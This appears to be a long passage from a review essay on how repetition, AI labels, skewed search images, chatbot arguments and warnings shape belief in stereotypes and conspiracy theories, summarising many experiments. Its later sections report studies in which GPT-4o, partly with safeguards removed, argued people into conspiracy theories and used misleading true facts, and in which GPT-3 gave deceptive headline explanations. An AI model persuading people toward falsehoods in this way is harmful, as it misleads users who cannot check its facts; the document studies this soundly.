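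Oğuz Taşbaş and Unkelbach (2022), in *Repeating stereotypes*, invented two groups of aliens so that participants would have no existing opinions about them. Participants learned favourable stereotypes about both groups, but saw those about one group repeatedly. They then read short CVs from aliens in a mock hiring task, and afterwards rated how true the stereotypes were. They believed the repeated stereotypes more and favoured applicants from the group those stereotypes described. A second experiment replicated the result and ruled out some rival explanations, such as better memory for the repeated traits or a general liking for the familiar.

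The hiring task matters because it links repetition to decisions about individuals such as Daniel, the invented job applicant. But participants knew nothing else about the aliens. Most people know some Italians, or at least know a good deal about them, so repetition might have less effect on what they believe about Italians.

Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, therefore tested stereotypes about real groups. They asked ChatGPT for widely known, favourable ones and chose 40, including "Women are nurturing", "Gay men are fashionable" and "Italians are family-oriented". No group or trait appeared twice. Sixty Americans saw 20 of the sentences for two seconds each, then rated all 40 from 1 (completely false) to 6 (completely true). The sentences they had just seen averaged 4.14 and the others 3.93.

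The effect size was 0.37 relative to the spread of individual changes, or about 0.29 relative to the spread of the ratings. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.36 points, so the gain is probably real but may be tiny. Repetition also raised truth ratings in a second experiment, even though the researchers openly presented the sentences as stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 100, ninety people rated the repeated sentences 65.6 on average and the others 63.2.

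Any effect from two seconds of exposure is surprising. Suppose a participant had already encountered the claim "Italians are family-oriented" a hundred times. If all encounters counted equally on a logarithmic curve like the one for trivia, one more would add about 0.004 points, roughly a fiftieth of what Mattavelli and colleagues found. Recent encounters must therefore count for much more than old ones. That makes a chatbot's latest answer more influential than the number of past encounters would suggest, but the gain may also fade, and the experiment measured belief only minutes after exposure.

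Repetition also made stereotypes seem more acceptable. Another 90 people saw the same kind of list, read an explanation of the harm that stereotypes do, and then rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group. They rated repeated stereotypes 42.1 out of 100 for wrongness and new ones 44.2, a small difference of about an eighth of the standard deviation of the ratings. Daniel Effron's earlier work on misdeeds suggests this happens because people grow less indignant about something they have encountered before and start to think it is common. A reader might therefore become more willing to use a stereotype in a hiring decision without believing it any more firmly.

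All of these stereotypes were favourable. Comparable experiments with hostile stereotypes about real groups seem to be missing, and Mattavelli and colleagues knew of none in 2024. In their other work, repetition increased belief in flattering statements about unknown individuals more than in unflattering ones. They suggest that people may need more than familiarity to believe something bad about a group, and that someone who keeps saying such things arouses mistrust. But they expect repetition to affect moral judgements more when the stereotype is hostile, because Effron found the clearest effects for acts that people strongly condemned at first. Until someone tests hostile claims such as "women are bad at maths" in the same way, evidence about the truth effect and hostile prejudice will remain indirect.

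### Whether a distrusted source blocks the effect

Distrust of a chatbot might cancel the effect of repetition on belief in its claims. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested a similar possibility with advertising in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. In their first experiment, 527 members of an online panel read 60 claims about invented brands. A red box marked some as "Advertising", a blue box marked others as "Study", and the rest had no label. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated these claims and 60 new ones, now all without labels.

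People rated the claims they had read before as truer than the new ones, and the original label made no significant difference. Advertising claims scored slightly lower than the other repeated claims (p = 0.052), but the gap was negligible. The share of claims that came from advertisers, 20 or 60 per cent, also made no difference, so people did not become more careful when they saw more advertising.

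Participants in the second experiment rated the truth of each claim when they first read it. This time they rated advertising claims lower from the start, and the truth effect disappeared. Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim store a mental note that it is true or false, which they can sometimes retrieve later. Across the studies pooled by Ye and colleagues, the truth effect was 0.10 when people had judged truth at the first reading and 0.47 when they had only read the claims. The protection may not last, because an earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder found that the truth effect returned after a week.

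Stronger grounds for distrust do work, at least in the short run. Ye and colleagues found 16 results from experiments that marked a source as unreliable, for example by telling people that every statement in a female voice was false. On average, repeated statements from such sources seemed less true than new ones (−0.73). A source known to be always wrong is rare outside a laboratory, and a chatbot is usually right. Distrust of chatbots therefore resembles distrust of advertising more closely, and probably gives about as little protection. (Warnings attached to the claim itself are a separate matter.)

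### How repetition changes the source's standing

Repeating a claim can also make the person who states it seem more credible. Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach (2026), in *Repeating statements increases source credibility*, showed 90 participants statements from 40 people, and repeated the statements from half of those people. Participants judged the repeated statements truer and the people who made them more credible. In a second experiment, with 65 participants, this credibility carried over to new statements from the same people. In a third, with 180 participants, the effect did not appear when participants had not first rated the truth of the statements. In a fourth, with 435 participants, it appeared whatever task they had done, so its absence in the third may have been due to chance or sample size.

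If this also holds for machines, a chatbot could gain authority by repeating what its users have heard elsewhere. A reader who has often heard that men suppress their feelings would easily accept the claim from a chatbot, think better of the chatbot, and then believe its next claim more readily, even though that claim may be about a group she has never met. An experiment that shows each claim only once would miss this effect. But the sources in these experiments were people, and nobody seems to have tried the same with a chatbot.

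### When a claim outlives its source

People often remember what they read but not where they read it. If they distrusted the source, forgetting it removes a reason for doubt, and the claim can become more persuasive than it was at first. Psychologists call this delayed increase the sleeper effect. Suppose a reader rates "men suppress their feelings" at 3 out of 7 because she found it on a forum known for misogyny, but would have rated it 4 if an unknown writer had said it. A month later she has forgotten the forum, and her rating rises towards 4.

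A sleeper effect requires the source to have lowered belief initially. The advertising label barely lowered it in Bell and colleagues' first experiment, so forgetting the label could do little to raise belief. The same probably applies to AI labels, which in most experiments barely changed belief compared with no label. But the minority of readers who believe a claim less because a machine wrote it could come to believe it more once they forget the source.

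Forgetting should also weaken the effect of machine authority. A reader who believed a claim more because she thought the chatbot was an expert loses that reason once she forgets where the claim came from. The increase in belief from repetition does not depend on remembering the source, and in Hassan and Barber's experiments it was still large after a week. Over months, how often people see a claim may therefore matter more than who made it, although none of these experiments followed readers for that long.

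### Paraphrase and the appearance of consensus

A chatbot rarely repeats a claim in the same words. One user might read that men suppress their feelings, and another that men tend to bottle things up. This variety would weaken the effect of repetition if repetition worked only by making a particular string of words easier to read, but would strengthen it if people treat different wordings as coming from separate sources.

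Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, tested both possibilities in three experiments with 718 Americans. People read true news headlines three times, mixed among others, and rated how interesting they were. In the first experiment, the headlines either kept their wording or came from different news outlets, so that "'Cocaine bananas' accidentally shipped to grocers in bungled drug deal" might also appear as "Cocaine found in banana shipment part of drug deal gone bad". In the second, a photograph beside each headline showed who had shared it, either one person three times or three people once each. The third combined the two. Participants then rated the headlines' truth from 1 to 6:

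| What varied | New headlines | Repeated, no variation | Repeated, with variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| Number of people sharing | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Wording and number of people | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised belief in every experiment, and varying the wording made no detectable difference. In the first two experiments, the results were 8.4 and 9.3 times more probable if variation had no effect than if it had one. Pillai and Fazio conclude that belief rises because repeating the meaning makes the idea easier to grasp, however it is worded. Ye and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between exact repetition and paraphrase, though only 16 of their 366 results came from paraphrases.

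Participants also kept poor count of who had said what. They estimated that headlines shared by one person had come from 1.92 people on average, and headlines shared by three people from 2.11. One persistent source therefore looked almost like two. Even the third of participants who best remembered the difference did not believe the three-person headlines more. People do respond to consensus when somebody tells them about it directly, for example that nearly all climate scientists agree, but they seem not to work it out from scattered encounters. (How much the agreement of several machines ought to count is another question.)

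AI makes paraphrasing easy, so political campaigners could use it to disguise mass repetition. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected posts that people had copied and pasted in two disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US election was stolen and the other that an elite was exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite the posts, which made the vocabulary 44 per cent more varied and kept most of the meaning. The researchers showed 1,200 people the copied posts, the rewritten posts or unrelated ones.

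The rewritten posts did not significantly raise belief in the exact claims (0.13 points on a six-point scale, 95 per cent interval −0.02 to 0.29), and neither did the copied posts. The rewritten posts did lead people to think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's general story. The copied posts had no significant effect on this perception, but the difference between the two was far from significant (p = 0.49), so it is too early to say that AI rewriting creates a stronger illusion of consensus. Belief started low, at about 2.5 out of 6, which makes a gain harder to detect. In an exploratory analysis, the rewritten posts raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans, who were also more inclined to believe them beforehand.

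A false impression of consensus matters for stereotypes because they are partly defined by wide acceptance. A campaign against a minority could persuade people that everybody thinks badly of the group before it persuaded them to agree, and some might then voice or act on a prejudice they had kept private. However, the AI in this experiment only rewrote the posts and had no authority as a source. A campaigner who wanted to suggest a popular movement would have good reason to hide the AI's role.

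### Learning from skewed samples

Pictures can teach a stereotype without repeating any claim. Imagine somebody who does not know what a peruker is (a wigmaker) and searches for pictures of one. If nine of the ten pictures show men, she will conclude that most perukers are men. This would be sensible if the pictures were a random sample of perukers. By a standard rule for estimating a proportion with no previous information, a person who sees *k* men among *n* people should estimate the share of men at

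(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

which gives 10/12, or 83 per cent, for nine men out of ten, and 50 per cent for five out of ten. The mistake is to treat search results as a random sample.

This differs from the truth effect, which depends on repetition. Seeing one picture nine times makes that picture easier to process but adds no evidence about perukers, whereas nine different pictures look like nine pieces of evidence even if the viewer sees each only once. The remedies differ too, because somebody who has learned from a skewed sample needs to know how the search engine or image generator chose the pictures.

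Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main languages of 37 countries, and later of 52, and found that the results showed a higher share of men in countries with greater gender inequality. They then showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four obscure trades, including peruker and lapidary (a cutter of gemstones). Men made up 90 per cent of the pictures for some trades, as in the search results for Hungary and Turkey, and half for others, as in those for Iceland and Finland.

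Beforehand, participants mostly guessed that members of these trades were men. After the balanced pictures, they named a woman as the likelier member 58 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent after the male-dominated ones. When choosing between a male and a female job applicant, they also picked the woman more often after the balanced pictures. The male-dominated pictures did not significantly strengthen the original guess in this experiment, so most of the difference came from the balanced pictures weakening it. A further experiment with 137 people compared sets that were 90 per cent male with sets that were 70 per cent female, and each moved people's guesses towards the gender it showed more often.

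The trades were deliberately obscure, so participants had little prior knowledge to compare with the pictures. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied familiar occupations. Women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. The gap was widest for occupations with high status and pay. In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 459 people, searching Google for pictures of occupations strengthened the association between women and youth in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

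Some of the pictures were accurate about the people they showed. Famous women on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than famous men, by their recorded ages. The error is to assume that what holds for celebrities also holds for accountants, which is the problem of projectability that Munton describes. Text can be a skewed sample too. Guilbeault and colleagues found that ChatGPT made women younger and less experienced than men when it wrote CVs. A recruiter who read many such CVs could therefore learn the association without reading a single sentence that stated it.

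In Glickman and Sharot's third experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers made by a widely used AI image generator, which showed White men too often. Participants chose White men as the most likely financial managers 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent of the time afterwards. The shift was modest, but it followed brief exposure to a job that most people already have some idea about.

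None of these experiments shows that people learned more because the pictures came from a machine. The experiments with AI-generated faces varied the stated author, which made no significant difference. The others varied what the pictures showed but not who had supposedly made or chosen them, so the same pictures in a printed brochure might have had the same effect. Machines may still matter a great deal because one search engine or image generator can show the same skew to millions of people.

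### Crossing repetition with an AI label

No published experiment seems to have varied both how often people see a prejudiced claim and whether it is labeled as coming from an AI. The closest is Glickman and Sharot's first experiment, in which the AI label influenced people's own first answers more as the rounds went on. This hints that people learn more from repeated contact with a supposed machine than with a supposed person, but each round showed new faces, so participants never saw the same claim twice.

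The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Half of the participants would read a list of stereotypes attributed to a chatbot, and the other half would read the same list attributed to a stranger. A week later, all participants would rate how true these statements and some new ones are, without seeing any labels. Each participant's truth effect is their average rating of the old statements minus their average rating of the new ones. The experiment would test whether this effect is larger in the chatbot group.

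In Mattavelli and colleagues' first experiment, the standard deviation of these individual differences was about 0.57 points. With the same spread, 390 readers per label would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.11 points, about half of the truth effect they found. An interaction of *d* = 0.2 can require 3,100 readers when each person rates only one claim, but this design needs far fewer because each reader is compared with herself. The list of claims would need to include hostile stereotypes as well as flattering ones. The study would also need a third group that saw no label, since a label naming a stranger might itself raise or lower belief.

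## Whether people yield to the machine or to its arguments

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its claims. If Anna, the invented reader from earlier, asks one whether men suppress their feelings, it will probably mention a survey, suggest a cause and answer her objections. If she ends up convinced, she may have yielded to the machine's authority, and then the claim alone would have worked nearly as well. She may instead have yielded to its arguments, which would have convinced her whoever gave them.

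If people yield to the machine's authority, hiding the fact that it is a machine should weaken its effect on belief. If its arguments persuade them, the effect should remain when that fact is hidden, but disappear when the machine gives no arguments. Labeling fixed texts as machine-written mostly changed belief little, but a conversation is a harder test because the machine can respond to each person's own reasons. Most of the evidence comes from conversations about conspiracy theories.

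### Hiding the machine

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that experts reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds, using facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor a more human tone made a significant difference.

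The disguise worked fairly well. In the "expert" group, 45 per cent later described their partner in words that implied a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the participants who suspected an AI did not change the result. The data were about 518,000 times more probable under a model that left out the label and the tone than under one that included them. The larger model had six extra terms, so the evidence against each term averages only a factor of about nine.

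This test has a weakness, because an expert is also an authority and the results would look the same if people deferred equally to the AI and the expert. *Artificial Influence?* added a partner with no special standing. Its 1,690 participants all talked to ChatGPT about a false or unsupported belief, but some thought they were talking to an expert and others to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not. The ChatGPT label also did not work better on people who thought AI was objective and knowledgeable. People apparently gave some extra weight to a partner they thought was an expert, but not to one they thought was an AI.

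In one experiment, an AI's arguments were more effective when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants who knew they were discussing a COVID conspiracy theory with an AI lost 7 points of confidence in the theory. Those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker lost about 13 (*d* = 0.30 for the difference). Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI (*d* = 0.52), the reverse of what the machine heuristic predicts.

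Ballot and colleagues had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the most trusting people in that group. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because if those 87 had lost 7 points each, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the average drop in the human-label group would still have been about 11 points. The difference from Boissin and colleagues' result may come from the medical subject or from growing wariness of chatbots. In an interview for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin warned that the source may still matter in other settings.

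Hiding the machine's involvement did not weaken its effect in any of these experiments, but damaging its reputation did in DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 per cent less. These people also wrote more and argued back more. People who think a chatbot is hostile to their side will therefore resist it somewhat, but most of the effect remained in this study.

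### Removing the arguments

*Just the facts* reports the opposite test, which kept the machine but removed its evidence. The researchers tested eight variations of GPT-4's conversations with 1,297 people about conspiracy theories. The conversations still reduced belief when the AI was brief, when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, and when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade them. The only variation with no detectable effect was the one in which the researchers told the model to persuade people without giving any counterevidence.

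The amount of information seems to matter as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on British policy questions. The AI moved opinion 4.1 points further than elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had practised against it. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, instead of nearly 300, and slowed it to human writing speed, its advantage fell to zero. The same machine wrote the shorter messages, so its authority cannot explain why the longer ones worked better.

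### Conversations about prejudice

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one conspiracy theory about Jews, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. A control group talked to the same model about working from home. A third group also talked to it about working from home, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory, and that such theories are dangerous.

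The third group received a machine's verdict without any reasons. The full debate lowered confidence by 13.1 points more than the control conversation and by 9.3 points more than the bare verdict. The verdict alone therefore lowered confidence by about 3.8 points more than the control conversation, or 29 per cent of the full debate's effect. This may overstate the machine's authority, since some people may have lowered their answers because they now knew what the researchers wanted. A human's verdict might have lowered confidence just as much.

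The arguments may have mattered so much partly because believers had very different grounds for their beliefs. Among people who thought that Jewish groups were deliberately changing the make-up of the US population, 60 per cent of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant. A general rebuttal would miss most of these claims, but a chatbot can answer whichever one a person brings up.

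Two other experiments tried to change attitudes toward a group rather than belief in a specific theory. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a language model act as a deep canvasser, someone who holds long, personal conversations that encourage people to see things from another person's perspective. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for transgender rights in terms that suited each person's moral values.

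| Subject | People | Control group | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 1,224 | Conversation about working from home | Belief down 13.1 points out of 100 (*d* = 0.64) | About half remained after five weeks |
| Undocumented immigrants | 1,108 | Conversation about smartphones | Prejudice down (*d* = −0.12) | Down 2.6 points out of 100 after five weeks |
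| Transgender rights | 2,877 | No conversation | Support up by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations | Not reliably different from zero after one week |

The large effect in the first row is on belief in a theory, and people can apparently give up a false belief about a group without liking the group any better. Rabb and colleagues found no overall change in how favourably people saw Jews. Among the 266 participants who had started with an unfavourable view, however, the debate raised favourability by 7.3 points compared with the control conversation (*d* = 0.45). The researchers estimated that about half of this gain lasted, but a direct comparison of the groups after five weeks found no significant difference.

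The results on transgender rights are the least secure. The control group had no conversation, so part of the effect could come from chatting to a polite partner or from guessing the purpose of the study. About 12 per cent of those assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. If the most hostile people left, the rest would look more supportive even if nobody had changed their mind. Under the worst assumptions about who left, only the increase in willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, stayed above zero.

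In the transcripts about immigrants, attitudes changed most when the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person admitted to having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only gave information did not predict any change. These are correlations, and people who readily admit to a lack of experience may change their attitudes more easily anyway. Still, a story can change how people feel about a group without offering much of an argument and without anyone treating the storyteller as an authority, so authority and argument may not be the only explanations.

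Changed attitudes may also fail to change behaviour. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), 658 White Americans talked to GPT-4o about Latin American immigrants or an unrelated topic. Conversations that stressed a shared American identity made participants less likely to see the immigrants as a separate group, but the researchers emphasise the gap between seeing immigrants differently and actually helping them.

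### When the model argues for a falsehood

If arguments persuade people whoever makes them, a machine should be able to argue them into a false belief as well as out of one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this with 2,724 Americans in three experiments. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. The first experiment used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third told the standard version to use only accurate information. The table shows the average change in belief, out of 100:

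| Version of the model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was no more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth, but very large shifts in belief were more common. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 8 per cent when it argued for it.

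People's prior trust in AI did not consistently affect the results, which again counts against authority as the main cause. The conversations did, however, raise trust in AI, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people whom the model had argued towards a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. Participants also found the arguments for the theories stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. A machine can therefore gain authority by arguing well for something false, much as a speaker can gain credibility by repeating a claim.

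The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 17.7 points and ended lower than it had started. This correction was immediate and addressed what each person had read. People who pick up a false claim from a chatbot at home are unlikely to get a similar correction.

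The instruction to be accurate worked partly because, in about 15 per cent of conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. In the remaining conversations, the instruction weakened the model's case but did not make it harmless. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. Across all three experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by 8 to 13 points.

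### Misleading explanations of headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues separated a machine's verdict from its reasons more directly in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). They asked 589 Americans to rate the truth of 20 news headlines from 1 to 5, read feedback from an AI, and revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was wrong.

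*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and that a misleading explanation added another 0.32. The verdict therefore accounted for about 69 per cent of the combined effect, compared with 29 per cent in the experiment on antisemitic theories. The two experiments measured different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The gap probably arose because people had no settled opinion about obscure headlines, whereas Rabb and colleagues' participants already believed their theories and could give reasons for them. If so, a machine's unexplained verdict should influence readers most when it concerns a group they know little about.

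People who trusted the AI more were more easily misled by verdicts it gave without explanation. Adding an explanation did not detectably change this relationship, so people seem to have responded to the AI's reasons while still deferring to it. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, when the AI's feedback could already have affected it. People who said they knew more about a subject were no less likely, and if anything more likely, to believe a false headline that came with a misleading explanation.

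Danry and colleagues also found that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Honest feedback often confirms what a person already thinks, which leaves less to revise, so this result doesn't establish that lies are more persuasive. Because all the feedback came from an AI, the experiment also cannot show whether feedback from a human would have changed ratings as much.

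### Facts the reader cannot check

An argument states facts and draws a conclusion from them. Suppose the chatbot tells Anna that men cried less than women in 30 surveys, and concludes that men suppress their feelings. She can judge for herself whether the conclusion follows, and might object that people who cry less may be less sad. But she cannot tell from the screen whether the 30 surveys exist. If she takes the chatbot's word for them, she is still deferring to it about the surveys, even if she judges for herself what they show about men.

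People seem to check, to some extent, whether a conclusion follows from the facts given. In the headline experiment, misleading explanations raised belief in false headlines less when it did not. People are worse at checking the facts themselves. When Costello and colleagues used the model without safeguards to argue for conspiracy theories, about a fifth of its factual claims scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, yet it was as persuasive as when it argued against the theories. It lost much of its effect when the false claims were removed, which suggests that people had accepted them without checking.

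Experiments that credit "the arguments" therefore show that people do not defer more to machines than to people, but they have not ruled out deference itself. Boissin and colleagues' participants accepted the same unchecked facts just as readily from a supposed expert, and *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. People appear to provisionally trust anyone who offers specific, relevant facts, which benefits language models because they can produce so many.

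It is uncertain how far any of this applies to stereotypes, because nobody seems to have had a chatbot argue for a prejudiced claim about a social group and then measured belief in it. The nearest evidence that such arguments can do harm is a British experiment without AI, which Rabb and colleagues cite. In it, 57 people showed more prejudice after reading a conspiracy theory about Jews and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

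Stereotypes may be easier than conspiracy theories to defend with facts. A theory about a secret plot usually needs some fabricated evidence, so a chatbot that has to be accurate struggles to support it. A chatbot defending "men suppress their feelings" could correctly report the invented survey's figure for men, leave out the one for women, and let Anna conclude that men are made that way. Telling the chatbot to be accurate would not prevent this, and checking its figures would not reveal the omission.

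## Whether disclaimers and warnings help

A reader who cannot check a chatbot's facts might still benefit from a warning. How much it helps depends on what it tells her. Suppose Anna's chatbot says that men suppress their feelings by nature, and she also sees one of these notices:

1. A general notice: "This chatbot can make mistakes."
2. A bias warning: "This chatbot exaggerates differences between men and women."
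3. A correction: "There is no good evidence that men suppress their feelings by nature."

If Anna has no opinion of her own about the chatbot's claims and thinks it is right nine times out of ten, she should be 90 per cent sure of each claim. If the general notice persuades her that the chatbot is right only eight times out of ten, she should be 80 per cent sure. Her belief in the prejudiced claim falls by 10 percentage points, but so does her belief in a correct train time, because the notice gives no information about which claims are wrong. The notice can improve her judgement only if it prompts her to check the claims.

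The bias warning lets her keep trusting the chatbot about trains while doubting what it says about men and women. But she will also doubt its true claims on that subject, such as that men die younger than women in most countries. If she concludes that the chatbot would report a difference whether or not there was one, she should ignore what it says about the difference and go back to what she believed before. The correction changes her belief only in the claim it addresses, provided she trusts whoever wrote it.

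A notice helps only if it lowers belief in false claims more than in true ones. Otherwise it just makes readers more sceptical in general.

### General notices

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a chatbot disclaimer with both good and bad advice. About 400 Americans answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and two questions about how many objects a picture showed. After each answer they read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their minds. For about 100 of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the estimates, it counts only people who adopted the suggested number almost completely:

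| Task | Quality of the advice | Followed without reminder | Followed with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Bad | 56% | 44% |
| Logic | Good | 66% | 71% |
| Estimation | Bad | 32% | 21% |
| Estimation | Good | 47% | 39% |

On the logic questions, the reminder led people to follow less bad advice (p = 0.05) without reducing how much good advice they followed. On the estimates, they followed less of both. Only the fall for bad advice was significant, but the two falls were similar in size. The reminder made no significant difference under looser definitions of following advice. The logic result is promising but tentative, since it comes from fewer than 200 answers per group and is one of many comparisons.

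The reminder may have helped with logic because people had just worked through the question and could compare the advice with their own reasoning. People could also check the advice in the tissue-sample task, in which an AI repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used that task to test warnings in three experiments. In the first, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time and others that it was right 80 per cent of the time. Stressing the errors did more to stop people from following bad advice and adopting the AI's bias. The two messages contain the same information, so the difference must come from what they emphasise.

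In the second experiment, with 198 participants, a general message about possible errors and biases also reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted. The third added a group of 78 people who worked without the AI, and they made fewer errors than people who used it, even those who had been warned. A warning can therefore reduce the harm from a biased adviser but still leave people worse off than having no adviser.

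Telling people to be sceptical of AI advice does not reliably improve their judgement. *Interacting with fallible AI* compared an instruction to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice with plain information about the AI. The instruction improved the joint performance of person and machine in only one of four experiments, and performance tended to get slightly worse in two of the others. In *But it sounded confident*, the accuracy of a chatbot's medical advice had the strongest effect on how much people trusted it. The effect of disclaimers on people's willingness to seek a second opinion varied with the symptoms.

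None of these experiments used claims about social groups. A general notice is likely to help less with such claims than it did with logic questions and tissue samples. Participants can catch an AI's mistake about a tissue sample by looking at the sample again, but rereading "men suppress their feelings" doesn't show whether it is true.

### Warnings about a particular bias

A bias warning is most useful when it gives the direction and size of the bias. If somebody tells the invented recruiter that her program scores men 30 points too low, she can add the 30 points back and use its scores for everyone. After a general notice, she can only give the scores less weight. If she halves that weight from 0.4 to 0.2, men still lose 6 points, down from 12, and she loses half the benefit of the accurate scores for women.

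Warnings can make people reject accurate claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT's corrections of economic misconceptions were less effective when people were warned that it was biased against their own party. They tested two versions of the warning. The milder one, which said only that the training data leaned towards the other side, reduced the effect of the corrections by 23 per cent, almost as much as the strong one. Both reduced it significantly more than a general notice that AI can be biased and is not a definitive source of truth. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, 34 per cent gave it up completely when they saw no warning, compared with 22 per cent after the strong warning.

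The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists without inventing evidence, so the warnings mostly helped people keep mistaken beliefs. The warnings contained only factual statements. ChatGPT never argued for a misconception, so the experiment could not show whether the warnings would have weakened false arguments even more. For claims about social groups, the danger is that someone who reads that a chatbot favours immigrants may dismiss its accurate reply to a slander about them.

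In *GLEaN* (2026), people who saw the biases in an image generator's pictures of social groups became less convinced that AI treats groups equally, and trusted its output less. This change in attitude toward the source may not carry over to belief in a particular claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* measured the two separately because someone can trust AI in general and still not rely on a given article.

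*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) similarly criticizes research on tools that explain how fairly an AI behaves, because most studies measure how fair people think the AI is rather than how well they decide with its help. Its experiment on parole decisions found that these explanations made the decisions fairer, which suggests that detailed information about a bias can help more than a brief warning.

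### Warnings against the truth effect

Hearing a claim again adds no evidence for it, so an ideal warning would remove the truth effect for true and false statements alike. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants about the effect and asked them to prevent it. In their first experiment, this made no significant difference. In the second, they added reminders and questions to make sure people had understood the instruction, and the truth effect shrank but did not disappear.

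A much simpler warning works if it comes early enough. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, showed people 36 trivia statements, half of them false, such as "Biking is the first event in a triathlon". Later, participants rated these and 36 new ones. In the second experiment, which had 282 participants and a delay of 20 minutes, some learned before reading that half of the statements were false. Others learned it only just before rating them, and the rest received no warning. The table shows what share of the statements they accepted as true:

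| Warning | New statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 78% |
| Before rating only | 46% | 80% |
| Before reading and before rating | 53% | 65% |

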